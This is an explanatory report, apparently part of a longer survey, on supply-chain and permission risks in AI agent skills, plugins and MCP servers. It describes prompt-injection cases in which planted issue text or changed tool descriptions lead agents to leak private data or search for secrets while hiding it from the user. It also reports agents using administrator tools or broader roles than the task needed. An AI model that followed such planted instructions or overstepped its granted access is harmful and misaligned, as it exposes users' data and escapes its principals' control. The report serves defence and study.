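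Cisco's scanner caught 91% of malicious skills in one test and 6.5% in another. The tests used different skills, but much of the gap probably comes from how the researchers turned the scanner's alerts into a verdict. *The Devil Wears Markdown*, which reported the 91%, set a minimum number of alerts for counting a skill as malicious. Harmless and malicious skills both had a median of one alert, so a threshold low enough to catch most malicious skills also flagged many harmless ones. With a small language model added, the scanner caught fewer malicious skills (85%) and flagged more harmless ones (40 of 60).

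Even a fairly accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Suppose 100 of a marketplace's 10,000 skills are malicious. The most balanced detector in *MalSkillBench* would catch about 87 of them but also flag about 1,535 of the 9,900 harmless skills, so only about one flagged skill in 19 would be malicious. VirusTotal would flag about 10 harmless skills but miss 78 malicious ones. A marketplace might block whatever VirusTotal flags and send the other detector's findings to human reviewers, if it can afford to have people read over 1,500 skills.

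The choice of test skills can also reverse the ranking of scanners. *MalSkillBench* includes 703 malicious skills from real attacks found in circulation. On those alone, the scanners ranked in almost the opposite order from their ranking on the full set, with VirusTotal among the best. VirusTotal did worse on the full set because the harmful step was often an instruction in ordinary language that looked like a reasonable part of the job, so it matched no signature. A scanner's success against last year's campaign is therefore a poor guide to its performance against a new one.

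### Malicious skills that passed the checks

After the January campaign, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill published on ClawHub, partly with Code Insight, a newer feature that analyses what the code does. According to TechInformed, the maintainers warned that scanning was "not a silver bullet". By April, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026), ClawHub had four layers of checks. It searched the code for suspicious patterns and the instructions for signs of prompt injection, asked a language model to assess each skill's description and permissions, and sent the files to VirusTotal.

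Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the marketplace between February and May 2026 and found five harmful skills that these checks had not blocked. Two installed malware that stole data from Macs. One of the two had a "pass" from ClawHub's automated audit until mid-May, although it used the same kind of false installation instructions as the January campaign. Another skill exploited a limit in the scanners.

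The remaining two contained no conventional malware. One posed as a financial adviser and steered users towards products that paid the skill's author a commission. The other had agents put their users' cryptocurrency into a scheme that benefited its operator. An antivirus program has little to detect in such skills because the harm lies in what the agent recommends or buys. A scanner would have to work out whose interests the instructions serve to recognise that harm.

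OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help to screen its skills. Unit 42 does not report how many harmful skills the scanners stopped, so its finding shows that some could get through but not how often. Tencent also found a skill that had passed ClawHub's checks and could fetch harmful code from a remote server. The server was no longer running, so Tencent simulated its replies to demonstrate the attack. Tencent and Unit 42's parent company both sell or distribute their own security tools.

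Even a better scanner cannot fully solve the problem in the Tencent case. If a skill downloads instructions or code each time it runs, a scan covers only what the remote address supplied on the day of the scan. Snyk's scanner flagged such downloads in 2.9% of ClawHub skills and in 21% of the confirmed malicious ones.

### Confirming flaws in honest tools

A scanner can also look for mistakes in tools that aren't malicious, such as an unchecked file name that lets an attacker run a command. Reading the code produces false alarms for these flaws too, because a dangerous operation may be unreachable or guarded by a safety check. Two research projects from 2026 therefore run the tool to check whether a suspected flaw is real.

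*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first traces each value a tool accepts through the code. It looks for values that can reach a dangerous operation, such as running a shell command, opening a file or fetching a web address, without a safety check. It then starts the server in a test environment and connects an agent to it. A language model writes requests meant to make the agent call the suspect tool with a harmful value, and revises them after each attempt. The system confirms a flaw only if the value reaches the dangerous operation and has a visible effect.

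Sun and colleagues ran VIPER-MCP on 39,884 open-source repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which now have entries in the public vulnerability catalogue. They also compared it with two other scanners on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two experts had judged free of such flaws:

| Scanner | Harmless servers flagged | Vulnerable servers missed |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 0% | 7.7% |
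| Cisco's MCP scanner | 24.6% | 73.1% |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 43.1% | 63.8% |

Cisco's scanner mainly checked the servers' descriptions and settings, which reveal little about mistakes in the code. MCPSafetyScanner tested the running servers without first reading their code, and often failed to reach the flaw.

The comparison is biased towards VIPER-MCP, which had first discovered the flaws in 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. It missed ten servers. Even if all ten were among the 63 whose flaws other people had found, its miss rate on those would be about 16%, far lower than its rivals' overall rates. It covers only three types of flaw, in servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, and it cannot test a server that needs an outside service to start. Testing a server takes about 15 minutes on average.

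*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SCAN-MCP, a system for finding flaws in combinations of tools as well as in single ones. For each pair of tools on a server, a language model judges whether the first could produce something the second would use, such as a file. The system links these pairs into chains of up to four tools and keeps only those that lead from untrusted input to a dangerous operation. The model then proposes a test and predicts its effect, for example that a certain file will appear. A person runs the test in an isolated virtual machine and confirms the flaw only if the predicted effect occurs.

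One confirmed chain involved a server that controls a web browser. It had separate tools for opening a page, clicking on it and uploading a file, all of which a browser assistant plausibly needs. When used in sequence on an attacker's page, these tools could send the attacker a private file from the user's computer. The vendor first replied that the problem was outside the scope of its security policy, then fixed it about two weeks later.

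SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports on 10,121 servers, and 8,422 of them (31%) concerned chains of tools. These are suspected flaws that nobody has confirmed. To estimate how many were real, Zha and colleagues drew a sample of 100 servers, balanced by programming language and marketplace, and tested every report on them. They ran four other scanners on the same servers:

| Scanner | Reports | Confirmed | Precision (share confirmed) |
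|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 82.7% |
| Language model alone | 126 | 64 | 50.8% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 191 | 70 | 36.7% |
| Semgrep | 141 | 27 | 19.1% |
| Cisco's mcp-scanner | 2 | 0 | 0% |

Nineteen of SCAN-MCP's 20 reports about chains were correct, and they covered nine servers. The researchers then tried to produce each of the 19 effects using only the last tool in the chain, and failed every time. This is good evidence that the danger came from combining the tools, and that reviewing each tool separately would have missed it. The language model working alone found six of the 19 chains, and the other three scanners found none.

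SCAN-MCP misses many flaws despite its high precision. Tencent's scanner found 43 genuine single-tool flaws that SCAN-MCP missed, so the 105 that SCAN-MCP found were at most 71% of the single-tool flaws on those servers. When Zha and colleagues switched off its filters, confirmed flaws rose from 124 to 168, but reports rose from 150 to 519. Its precision may also differ on large servers, because servers with at least 50 tools produced 31% of all chain reports but none of those in the sample.

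SCAN-MCP led to 124 confirmed flaws on 100 servers, while VIPER-MCP led to 106 across almost 40,000 repositories. Much of this difference in frequency probably comes from what each project counts. Sun and colleagues exclude tools whose purpose is to run arbitrary commands, while Zha and colleagues count an unrestricted command tool as a flaw. VIPER-MCP must also get an agent to make the harmful call, whereas SCAN-MCP's testers call the tools directly. An agent may refuse or alter a harmful value, so a real flaw can be hard to exploit through a conversation.

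SCAN-MCP checks only for chains within a single server. If the invoice assistant's file reader and mail tool come from different authors, neither author can find a risky combination by scanning their own server. To find one, a marketplace would have to know which tools each user already has.

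## Tools that change after approval

A review applies only to the version the reviewer read. If a firm approves the invoice assistant's mail tool in March and the assistant starts using a new version in April, nobody at the firm has checked the code that now sends its invoices. Users of the fake Postmark server were deceived this way, because a careful reviewer of its first versions would have found an ordinary mail tool.

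The usual defence is pinning, which keeps an installed component at one reviewed version until somebody decides to change it. Pinning a tool's version number should keep out new code from its author, but other things can change while the number stays the same. The tool's dependencies, which are packages written by other people, have their own versions. A server sends its tool descriptions whenever a host requests them, and the descriptions can change between requests. Someone else can also gain control of the repository that supplies the code, for instance by stealing the owner's password.

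Users of a remote server usually cannot pin its code. The operator can replace the program at any time, and the host will keep connecting to the same address.

A skill's effects can also change when the web pages it mentions change. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the company Manifold Security found 349 agent skills citing placeholder domains that now lead to scams. Placeholder domains are made-up web addresses used as examples. Even if a user pins every file in such a skill, the agent could still visit a scam page. The count does not show how many users, if any, were scammed.

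### One pinned server, 15 sets of dependencies

The most detailed measurements of a version pin failing come from Corelight, which sells network-monitoring products. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes what James Lagermann, a director there, found on an administrator's workstation in the company's lab. Coding assistants on the workstation started their MCP servers with a launcher, which downloads and runs a Python package. The settings named one exact version of each server. Nobody changed one server's settings over five weeks, but it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in that time. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the MCP development kit, the cryptography library and a library that handles login tokens.

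Lagermann traced the problem in one community server to the launcher, which ignored the server's lock file. Developers often declare dependencies loosely, for example as "version 2 or later", so that users receive fixes without waiting for a new release. A lock file makes an installation repeatable by listing the exact version of every dependency. This server's lock file also listed hashes, which are short strings computed from a file's contents that change if the contents do. Because the launcher used the loose declarations instead, it chose about 60 packages afresh from the public Python registry whenever it rebuilt the server's environment.

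Rebuilds were frequent. An assistant started one server 162 times in a week, and although most starts reused a stored copy, the store held 19 separate builds of the same release, about one for every two days. A hijacked version of a popular package may be available for only minutes or hours before somebody removes it, so a machine that rebuilds often is more likely to download it. In one week, the workstation's servers made more than 1,600 connections to 11 management systems, including the company's firewall, and a malicious dependency would have run with the same access.

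Lagermann's finding concerns exposure, and the 23 changes were version changes, not attacks. To see how common the weakness was, Corelight examined 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them (66%), the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry at every launch, at every installation, or at every build of a new image (a ready-to-run package of the server and everything it needs). These servers carry quite different levels of risk. A server that fetches packages at every launch can change several times a day, while one that fetches them only during a build stays the same until the next build. The 35 servers were not a random sample, so 66% is not an estimate for MCP servers in general.

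Lagermann notified the maintainers of the 23 servers or the services that listed them. One company that hosts an exchange for AI agents now checks submissions for the problem, and another vendor is repackaging its server.

Corelight then tested a stricter installation on five servers. It pinned each to a commit (one exact snapshot of a project's files), installed it once from a lock file with hashes, started the installed copy directly, and turned off update checks. Over the next two weeks the five servers started 457 times, and the list of installed packages always matched the one from the first day. This was expected, because nothing in the procedure fetched a package after installation. The test is good evidence that freezing a server is practical with existing tools. However, it did not include an attack, and the package list could still match if someone had edited a file on the machine.

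Freezing a server also preserves its known flaws until someone updates it. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of them mattered for security. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for vulnerabilities every night and updates them the next morning if he finds one. A small firm that installed a mail tool to send invoices probably won't do that, so a frozen tool may become more dangerous for it than one that updates itself.

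### Plugin4Shell and control of the repository

Pinning a plugin to an approved version protects the user only if the agent checks that it received that version. On 17 September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed a flaw in four coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that a marketplace pins a plugin by publishing the hash of the commit its reviewers approved. The agents requested that commit but did not check that the code they received matched it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the approved version.

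According to *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026), Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could have replaced a harmless installed plugin without the user clicking on anything. AIR argues that marketplaces could not fully solve the problem because the agent applies the pin on the user's own machine. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix inside the agent as one line of code that compares the received files with the pin and stops the installation if they differ.

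According to Trent, AIR built working demonstrations of the flaw in May and reported it in June. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code version 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex version 0.146.0. As of 21 September, according to Constantin, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google did not plan to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

AIR sells a remedy, and says in its post that customers of its Air Marketplace and Air Filter were not affected. But Anthropic and OpenAI changed their products in response, which strongly supports the technical finding. AIR's figures for scale are less well supported. It had earlier built a malicious skill as an experiment and reported that the skill reached more than 26,000 agents. The Hacker News (2026) advised scepticism about that number, which came only from AIR while it was launching a managed marketplace for skills.

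An attacker needs control of a plugin's repository to exploit Plugin4Shell. AIR counted 925 skills whose repositories were vulnerable to takeover, affecting 134,000 agents. The company calls these skills "hijacked", but its summary does not make clear whether criminals or its own researchers took them over, so the number is safer to use as a measure of exposure than as a count of attacks.

Bloom Security, which also sells protection for companies whose agents install software, found a related weakness in npm, the JavaScript registry. Npm lets a project publish packages automatically from its GitHub repository. According to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026), npm identified the trusted repository by its name instead of its permanent ID, so a new owner of the name could also gain the right to publish. Bloom identified more than 1,500 exposed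 packages with over 10 million downloads in total, and GitHub released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom's report. The exposed packages are of all kinds, not only tools for agents, but Bloom estimates that agents add about 70 packages a month to a typical company computer and up to about 350 to a developer's.

Attackers can also take over a project with its owner's credentials. *AI Skills 暗藏木馬！駭客竊取憑證、487個GitHub儲存庫遭波及* (2026), from the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報), describes a campaign called TrojanPony, in which attackers hid malware in imitations of popular coding skills. The malware stole developers' credentials, which the attackers used to infect other projects. The campaign affected 487 GitHub repositories. A user who avoided every imitation could still have received hostile code from a genuine repository whose owner had installed one.

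### A server that changed its description after three calls

A server can change the tool descriptions a model reads without any change to the server's code. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, August 2026), an account by the agent-security company Pillar Security, describes an MCP server that offered two simple tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it. The server counted each client's calls and, after three, began sending different descriptions, with instructions for the agent to look for login keys, cloud credentials and other secrets and to hide the search from the user. Pillar's researchers observed the change by sending harmless requests to the live server, and the behaviour matched the server's published source code.

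The hostile text was in that code from the beginning, so someone who read all of it could have found the text. Testing each tool once would have taken only two calls and shown nothing wrong. Pinning the code would not have helped, because the same version produced both the harmless and the hostile descriptions.

The attacker tried to spread the server through pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. On 10 August, one GitHub account sent 23 of them to unrelated AI and developer projects within 74 minutes. Seventeen would have added the remote server to a project's settings, four pointed to a hidden file on the user's computer, and two would have added a listing to a directory. When Pillar checked, maintainers had closed 19, four were still open, and GitHub showed none as merged. Deadbugz is evidence that somebody attempted this attack in public,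 but not that it harmed anyone.

According to Fogel, Invariant Labs showed in April 2025 that a server could change its description after the user had approved it. In the experiment, the new description led an agent to send the user's WhatsApp history to an attacker through a separate, trusted WhatsApp tool.

### Copied skills that turned malicious

The files behind a skill's marketplace listing can also change while the listing keeps its name and popularity. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, published in August 2026, traces one such case. On 2 July, someone created a GitHub organisation with a name similar to that of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied the tool's whole repository, including its skills. By 5 July the copied skills were on skills.sh, a marketplace owned by the cloud company Vercel, and were still identical to the originals.

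On 6 July the attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the repository. The skills stayed clean until 11 July, when the attacker added to the skills a setup document with instructions for agents to download and run a program for stealing credentials. That day, one of the skills ranked eighth on the marketplace's trending list. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks, and an agent opened the setup document only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. A reviewer who read only the main files after 11 July would still have missed the attack.

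The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the Python registry. Others identified one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The malicious skills stayed on skills.sh for three weeks, until Zenity Labs reported them. Vercel and GitHub then removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours. Two packages and one family of skills are a small sample, but this suggests that PyPI, the older registry, had far more people monitoring it or better monitoring tools.

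By 2 August the marketplace displayed more than 1.7 million installations for the family. This total is a poor guide to the number of victims, which Zenity Labs does not know. It counts installations rather than people, combines several skills that refer to one another, and includes installations from before the skills became malicious. Some of the installations may also have been automated downloads, because one skill already showed 2,264 on 5 July, which is a lot for a three-day-old copy from an unknown account.

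The removals by Vercel and GitHub support Zenity Labs' finding that the skills were malicious. However, anyone who had installed a copy still had to delete it, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

Pinning the skills' files would have kept whichever instructions the user installed, which were harmless on 8 July but malicious on 12 July.

### What the remedies leave uncovered

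A lock file is the most direct way to address the drift that Corelight measured. Exact versions matter because even a narrow version range accepts patch releases, the smallest kind of update. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* warns that the malicious versions in one series of attacks were patch releases. Stacklok makes a product for running MCP servers, but following its advice to keep a lock file with the code doesn't require buying anything. A lock file has no effect if the launcher ignores it, and it keeps any malicious dependency that was already present when the developer created the file.

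A program can detect any change to a file by comparing the file's hash with an earlier one, but a matching hash doesn't show that the original file was safe. The comparison also misses changes to files that nobody hashed. The setup document in the Paperclip copies contained instructions for agents to fetch a program from the attacker's server, and the attacker could replace that program repeatedly without changing the skill's hash.

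A digital signature connects a file to whoever holds the signing key. It can expose an impostor package such as postmark-mcp, if users know whose signature to expect. It gives much less protection when an attacker takes over the genuine publisher's systems. OffSeq's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) describes attackers who took control of the automated systems that build and sign packages, which let them produce malicious packages with valid signatures. An earlier OffSeq summary therefore advised against treating npm's verification badges or Microsoft's verified-publisher badges as signs of safety. Both are brief threat bulletins and weak sources for the details of the campaign, but this limit on what signatures can show follows from how they work.

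None of these measures replaces a review of each new version. Bishop Fox, a security-testing company, recommends that organisations keep an internal registry of approved plugins and review the code again before they move a pin. Docker pins the MCP servers in its catalogue to specific commits. When someone proposes a newer commit, Claude Code and Codex examine the changes and report any risks before a person makes the final decision. This makes frequent reviews practical, but Docker acknowledges that an agent reading untrusted code can follow malicious instructions hidden in it. A human or AI reviewer who reads only the changes to the server's own code would miss a hostile dependency. Reviewing each version also delays urgent fixes.

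To catch changes like the one in Deadbugz, Fogel recommends that the host store a fingerprint of every tool description when the user approves a server. If a description later changes, the host should tell the user and require fresh approval before the tool can influence sensitive actions. This would have exposed the altered descriptions immediately. But the Deadbugz server also sent its hostile instructions through MCP prompts, which are ready-made texts that a server can offer to a host, and fingerprints of the tool descriptions would not have covered those.

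Legitimate servers also change their descriptions. Dubey (2026), who runs a web agency that depends on MCP servers, lists altered descriptions and argument schemas among the ordinary changes users should expect in *MCP Servers Change Under You*. If a host asked for approval after every edit, most requests would be about harmless changes, and users might stop reading them. Asking only when a tool gains a new argument or ability would interrupt users less often, but it would miss a case like Deadbugz, which needed only new wording.

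Asking users to approve the tool again would not have stopped postmark-mcp either. Its malicious update left the description unchanged, so the host would have had nothing new to show the user. Someone had to compare the two versions of the code or watch what the tool did when it ran to catch the change.

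## Permissions wider than the task

The damage a malicious update can do depends on the access the tool already has. If the invoice assistant's mail tool runs on a remote server and its token only permits sending, a malicious version can copy outgoing invoices but cannot read the inbox. The same limit also reduces the damage when injected text misleads the agent or the agent makes a mistake on its own.

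Least privilege is the principle that a program should use "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975, quoted in *SkillScope* by Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Over-privilege is access granted or used beyond that. A payroll program does the same job every month, so an administrator can work out its permissions once. An agent's job changes with every request, so a permission that one request needs may be excessive for the next.

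### Three kinds of excess access

Suppose the user asks the assistant whether a customer has replied about the March invoice. The assistant only has to search the mailbox and read a message or two. But when the user connected the mail account, they accepted a consent page that listed permission to read, send and delete mail.

The assistant may find the reply, report it and do nothing else, leaving its permissions to send and delete unused. Anyone who steals the token or misleads the assistant can still use those permissions.

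A tool can also do more than the task needs. For example, the assistant might call a tool to check for replies, and the tool's code might also delete each message after reading it. The fault is in the tool, because calling it was a sensible choice.

An agent may also pick a stronger tool than it needs. Suppose it has a read-only search tool and a mailbox-administration tool that can also search. When the search tool times out, the agent switches to the administration tool instead of retrying.

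A read-only token would prevent sending and deleting in all these cases. It would not stop a tool from reading too much, because permission to read mail often covers the whole mailbox. It would also be too narrow if the user then asked the agent to send the customer a reminder.

Unused access is common in ordinary computing. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs that build and test code) in which 99.8% had more access than they needed. Neither figure is about agents, but agents usually reach data through access controls that organisations designed for people and ordinary programs.

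### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that an attacker misleads into using its authority on the attacker's behalf. The program has permission to take the harmful action, though the attacker does not. The service that receives the request carries it out because the program's credentials are valid.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats prompt injection as a form of this problem. Someone who emails the user has no right to delete anything in the user's mailbox. But if the assistant follows an instruction in the email to delete a conversation, it acts with the user's authority, and the mail provider has no reason to refuse.

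In May 2025, Invariant Labs demonstrated the problem in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, using GitHub's official MCP server, which lets agents work with code repositories. The researchers planted instructions in an issue, a public post reporting a bug or requesting a change. An agent that read the issue followed the instructions, opened the user's private repositories and published data from them. The attack resembles the GitHub leak that Shen and colleagues describe, but researchers staged this one.

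According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the agent could reach the private data because the server worked with the user's own account. The server's code had no bug. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that developers could avoid the attack by checking each action, but that the researchers suspected many users chose "always allow".

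Parkinson and colleagues show that when a user logs in with an older type of GitHub token that covers all repositories, the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. The agent needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues of one repository. A token that permitted only reading that repository would have prevented the attack, even if the agent had treated the planted text as genuine.

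An MCP server can be a confused deputy too. The Model Context Protocol's security guide describes a proxy server that connects many client programs to an outside service under a single identity. Once a user has approved the proxy, the outside service may store that approval and skip its consent page when a different client asks for access, even if that client belongs to an attacker. The guide therefore requires the proxy to record which clients each user has approved and to show its own consent page for any client the user has not yet approved.

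### Stolen tokens

An attacker who steals a token can use its permissions without misleading anyone. In August 2025, attackers obtained tokens belonging to Drift, a website chat product owned by the sales-software company Salesloft. Drift's customers had connected it to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' customer records. The attackers used the tokens to copy those records in bulk, then searched them for passwords and cloud keys. Google's threat intelligence team, which investigated, said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

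The requests appeared to Salesforce to come from an integration that each customer had approved. The breach involved no prompt injection, and better behaviour by a model would not have prevented it. Tokens with narrower permissions would not have stopped the theft, but they would have reduced what each stolen token could access. A chat product may need to add a sales enquiry to a customer's records, but it does not need access to all of them to do so.

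### Skills that do more than the user asked

Wu and colleagues measured how often skills exceed a user's request. They count an action as over-privileged for a task if the request did not authorise it or if the agent could complete the task without it. In one example, a skill records periods of concentrated work and draws a chart of them. When a user asks for last week's chart, the skill's instructions also direct the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect the computer's network settings and command history.

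The SkillScope system first maps the actions in a skill's instructions and scripts, and a language model picks out those that do not clearly fit the skill's stated purpose. It then writes user requests that should lead to each suspect action. It runs each request twice in an isolated environment, once with the skill as published and once with the action removed. A model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the second run still gave the user what they wanted.

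Of 68,312 skills, 8,328 contained a suspect action, and SkillScope confirmed over-privilege in 6,590 (9.6%). Plain-language instructions caused the over-privilege in 5,541 skills and scripts caused it in 1,498, with 449 skills counted in both groups. A check that read only the scripts would have missed about three-quarters of the over-privileged skills. Not all of these skills are malicious, because a developer can cause the same problem with a vague instruction to gather plenty of context.

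Wu and colleagues checked a sample of 300 confirmed skills by hand and estimated that 94% of the findings were correct. In a separate test of 200 labelled skills, SkillScope caught 95 of the 100 over-privileged ones and wrongly flagged 6 of the 100 others. If it wrongly flagged 6% of all harmless skills, false alarms would make up more than half of the 6,590. The manual check is better evidence because it sampled the findings themselves, and the harmless skills in the labelled test may have been harder to classify than average.

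SkillScope also found over-privileged behaviour in 7,033 (42%) of the 16,743 requests it generated. It designed these requests to trigger suspect actions, so the percentage is not an estimate for ordinary requests.

### Agents that choose stronger tools

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (June 2026), Yang, Bu and colleagues tested whether agents choose more powerful tools than a task requires. They wrote 544 scenarios in areas such as education, healthcare and databases, each with a user request and six simulated tools, three with narrow access and three with broader. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each of the six tools could complete the task alone.

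Every narrow tool returned a temporary error on the first call and worked on a retry. The broad tools always worked immediately. Yang and colleagues counted a run as over-privileged if the agent used a broad tool before trying every narrow one. In one scenario, the user asked an agent to enrol a student on a course. The agent tried the ordinary enrolment tool and got an error that the service was briefly unavailable. It then used an administrator's tool that forced the enrolment through without the usual checks, although two other ordinary tools were available.

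Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Two small models, Qwen3-8B (64.9%) and Llama 3.1 8B (55.9%), had the highest rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 were below 10%. The agents used administrator rights or skipped safety checks more often than they extended an action to extra people or records.

These rates mainly measure how agents respond to errors. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Real tools do not fail on every first call, so the rates would probably be lower in normal use. The models are also older than today's leading ones.

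Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues applied one such method to two small models, and both became much better at refusing. But over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. This makes sense because a request such as enrolling a student contains no bad intent for the model to detect.

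Similar mistakes happen in real work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company where someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automated check detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

### Broad rules that users write

Users also widen permissions themselves. In Claude Code, a user can write an allow-rule, which lets the agent run certain commands without asking. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands. It adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any command that starts a language interpreter such as Python.

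Anthropic treats a rule for Python as practically equivalent to a rule for everything, because a Python program can delete files, send data over the internet or start other programs. It does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly half of active users had given the agent practically unlimited use of the shell; otherwise, about a quarter had.

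The share of users with a rule grew by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. Anthropic published these figures to support its new default, in which a classifier reviews actions instead of the user, so it had a reason to emphasise how carelessly people grant access. Under this default, Claude Code ignores allow-rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, because they would let commands bypass the classifier.

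### Narrower scopes under MCP

The simplest remedy is to give the token fewer scopes. Under the Model Context Protocol's current specification, *Authorization* (2026), a client first contacts a protected server without a token. The server rejects the request and should list the scopes that the request needs. The client should then ask the user for only those scopes. In the mail example, the server would list permission to read, and the consent page would not mention sending or deleting.

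If the user later asks the assistant to send a reminder, the server refuses the call and returns an error that identifies the missing scope. The client asks the user to approve the addition, gets a new token and tries again. The Model Context Protocol added this process, called step-up authorization, in its November 2025 version. Clients must also specify which server a token is for, and servers must reject tokens issued for another service, so a token stolen from a calendar server should not work on the mail server.

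The server's author decides what scopes exist. If a mail service offers a single scope for all mailbox operations, the client cannot request less. When a server does not name the scopes it needs, the client should request every scope on the server's published list. Under the specification, that list is meant to contain only the minimum for basic use, but a careless author can list every scope.

Permissions also build up. At each step-up, the client requests the new scope along with all the scopes it requested before, so earlier operations keep working. After the assistant has sent one reminder, its token permits both reading and sending, even if every later task only requires reading. The specification has no procedure for giving up a scope when a task ends.

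WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) gives the example of a user who grants an administrator scope when connecting a server. Three hours later, the agent asks to delete a production database. The call goes ahead because the token is valid and its scope is sufficient. MCP has no standard way for the server to check that the user is still there and agrees. WorkOS sells login software, but its example follows from the protocol's rules. The Agentic AI Foundation expects step-up authorization and refresh tokens, which let a client renew its access without another login, to become more important as agents keep working long after the user's last message.

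These optional rules apply only to servers reached over the web. A local server normally uses the credentials the user puts in its settings, so it has whatever access they grant. Research cited by Errico and colleagues found more than 1,800 MCP servers on the public internet that required no authentication.

### Permissions for one task or one step

A token's scopes usually stay the same across many tasks. A stricter system would set permissions separately for each task, or check every call against the task. Surapani and colleagues favour checking, at each call, both that the credential is valid and that the user has delegated that particular action.

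SkillScope does something similar by rewriting skills. When it confirms that an action is sometimes over-privileged, it adds a condition to the skill's instructions. For example, the agent may be told to send the report to Telegram only if the user asked for that. It also splits scripts so that the agent can run the necessary part without the rest.

Wu and colleagues tried this on 95 over-privileged skills. The number of times a skill took an over-privileged action in a task fell from 472 to 54, and the agent still completed all 249 legitimate tasks. When the researchers instead removed the suspect actions, the agent completed only 144 (57.8%), because some of the tasks needed those actions. The rewritten skills also worked in Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Trae, where over-privileged actions fell by 86–90%.

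The perfect completion rate may be inflated, because SkillScope seems to have derived its conditions from the same tasks used in the test. The conditions are also only text that the agent reads. Wu and colleagues found that agents sometimes overlooked them in long instructions, and a malicious publisher could leave them out of the next version.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a system that would enforce limits outside the model. An agent would normally hold a small set of permissions and could borrow more for a limited time, up to a maximum its owner sets. Borrowing would use up a budget, and more powerful permissions would use more of it. Reading might take 1 unit, writing 3 and administration 9. The agent would see these amounts while planning, so it would have a reason to prefer weaker tools and return permissions early.

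The price would also rise as the agent approached a forbidden combination, such as the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. If φ is the share of the combination that the agent already has, the system multiplies the cost by

1 / (1 − φ)

The multiplier is 1.5 with one of the three parts and 3 with two. The system always refuses the third part. It also keeps a record of what the agent has read, so giving up permission to read mail would not reset the count.

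This would have stopped the GitHub attack, but it would also interfere with ordinary work. The invoice assistant reads private mail, some of it from strangers, to look up the customer's address. That gives it two parts of the forbidden combination, so the system would not let it send the invoice in the same session. Somebody would have to start a new session and supply the address. Parkinson and colleagues propose the system but have not tested how well it works.

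### Training agents to use less access

Besides limiting what agents can do, researchers have tried to get them to choose tools with less access. The easiest way is to instruct them to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry before using a stronger one. Yang and colleagues found that this instruction made agents choose over-privileged tools less often, but it became less effective once tools started to fail.

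They then trained three small Qwen3 models, first on examples of restrained behaviour and then by reinforcement learning, which scored each attempt at a task. The score was highest when the model finished with narrow tools and lowest when it used a broad tool too early. Over-privileged choices by Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its results on general tests barely changed. The training scenarios differed from those in the test, but in both, the narrow tools failed once and then worked, so the models may partly have learned that a second try always succeeds.

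In August 2026, Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained an agent on tasks that it carried out with real commands and MCP calls in a closed environment. Their system rates each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority:

- changing data
- running code
- reaching outside the environment
- reading secrets
- affecting a wide range of things
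- making changes that last

It takes the highest rating that the agent reached on each during the run and compares it with what the task required:

excess = max(0, authority used − authority needed)

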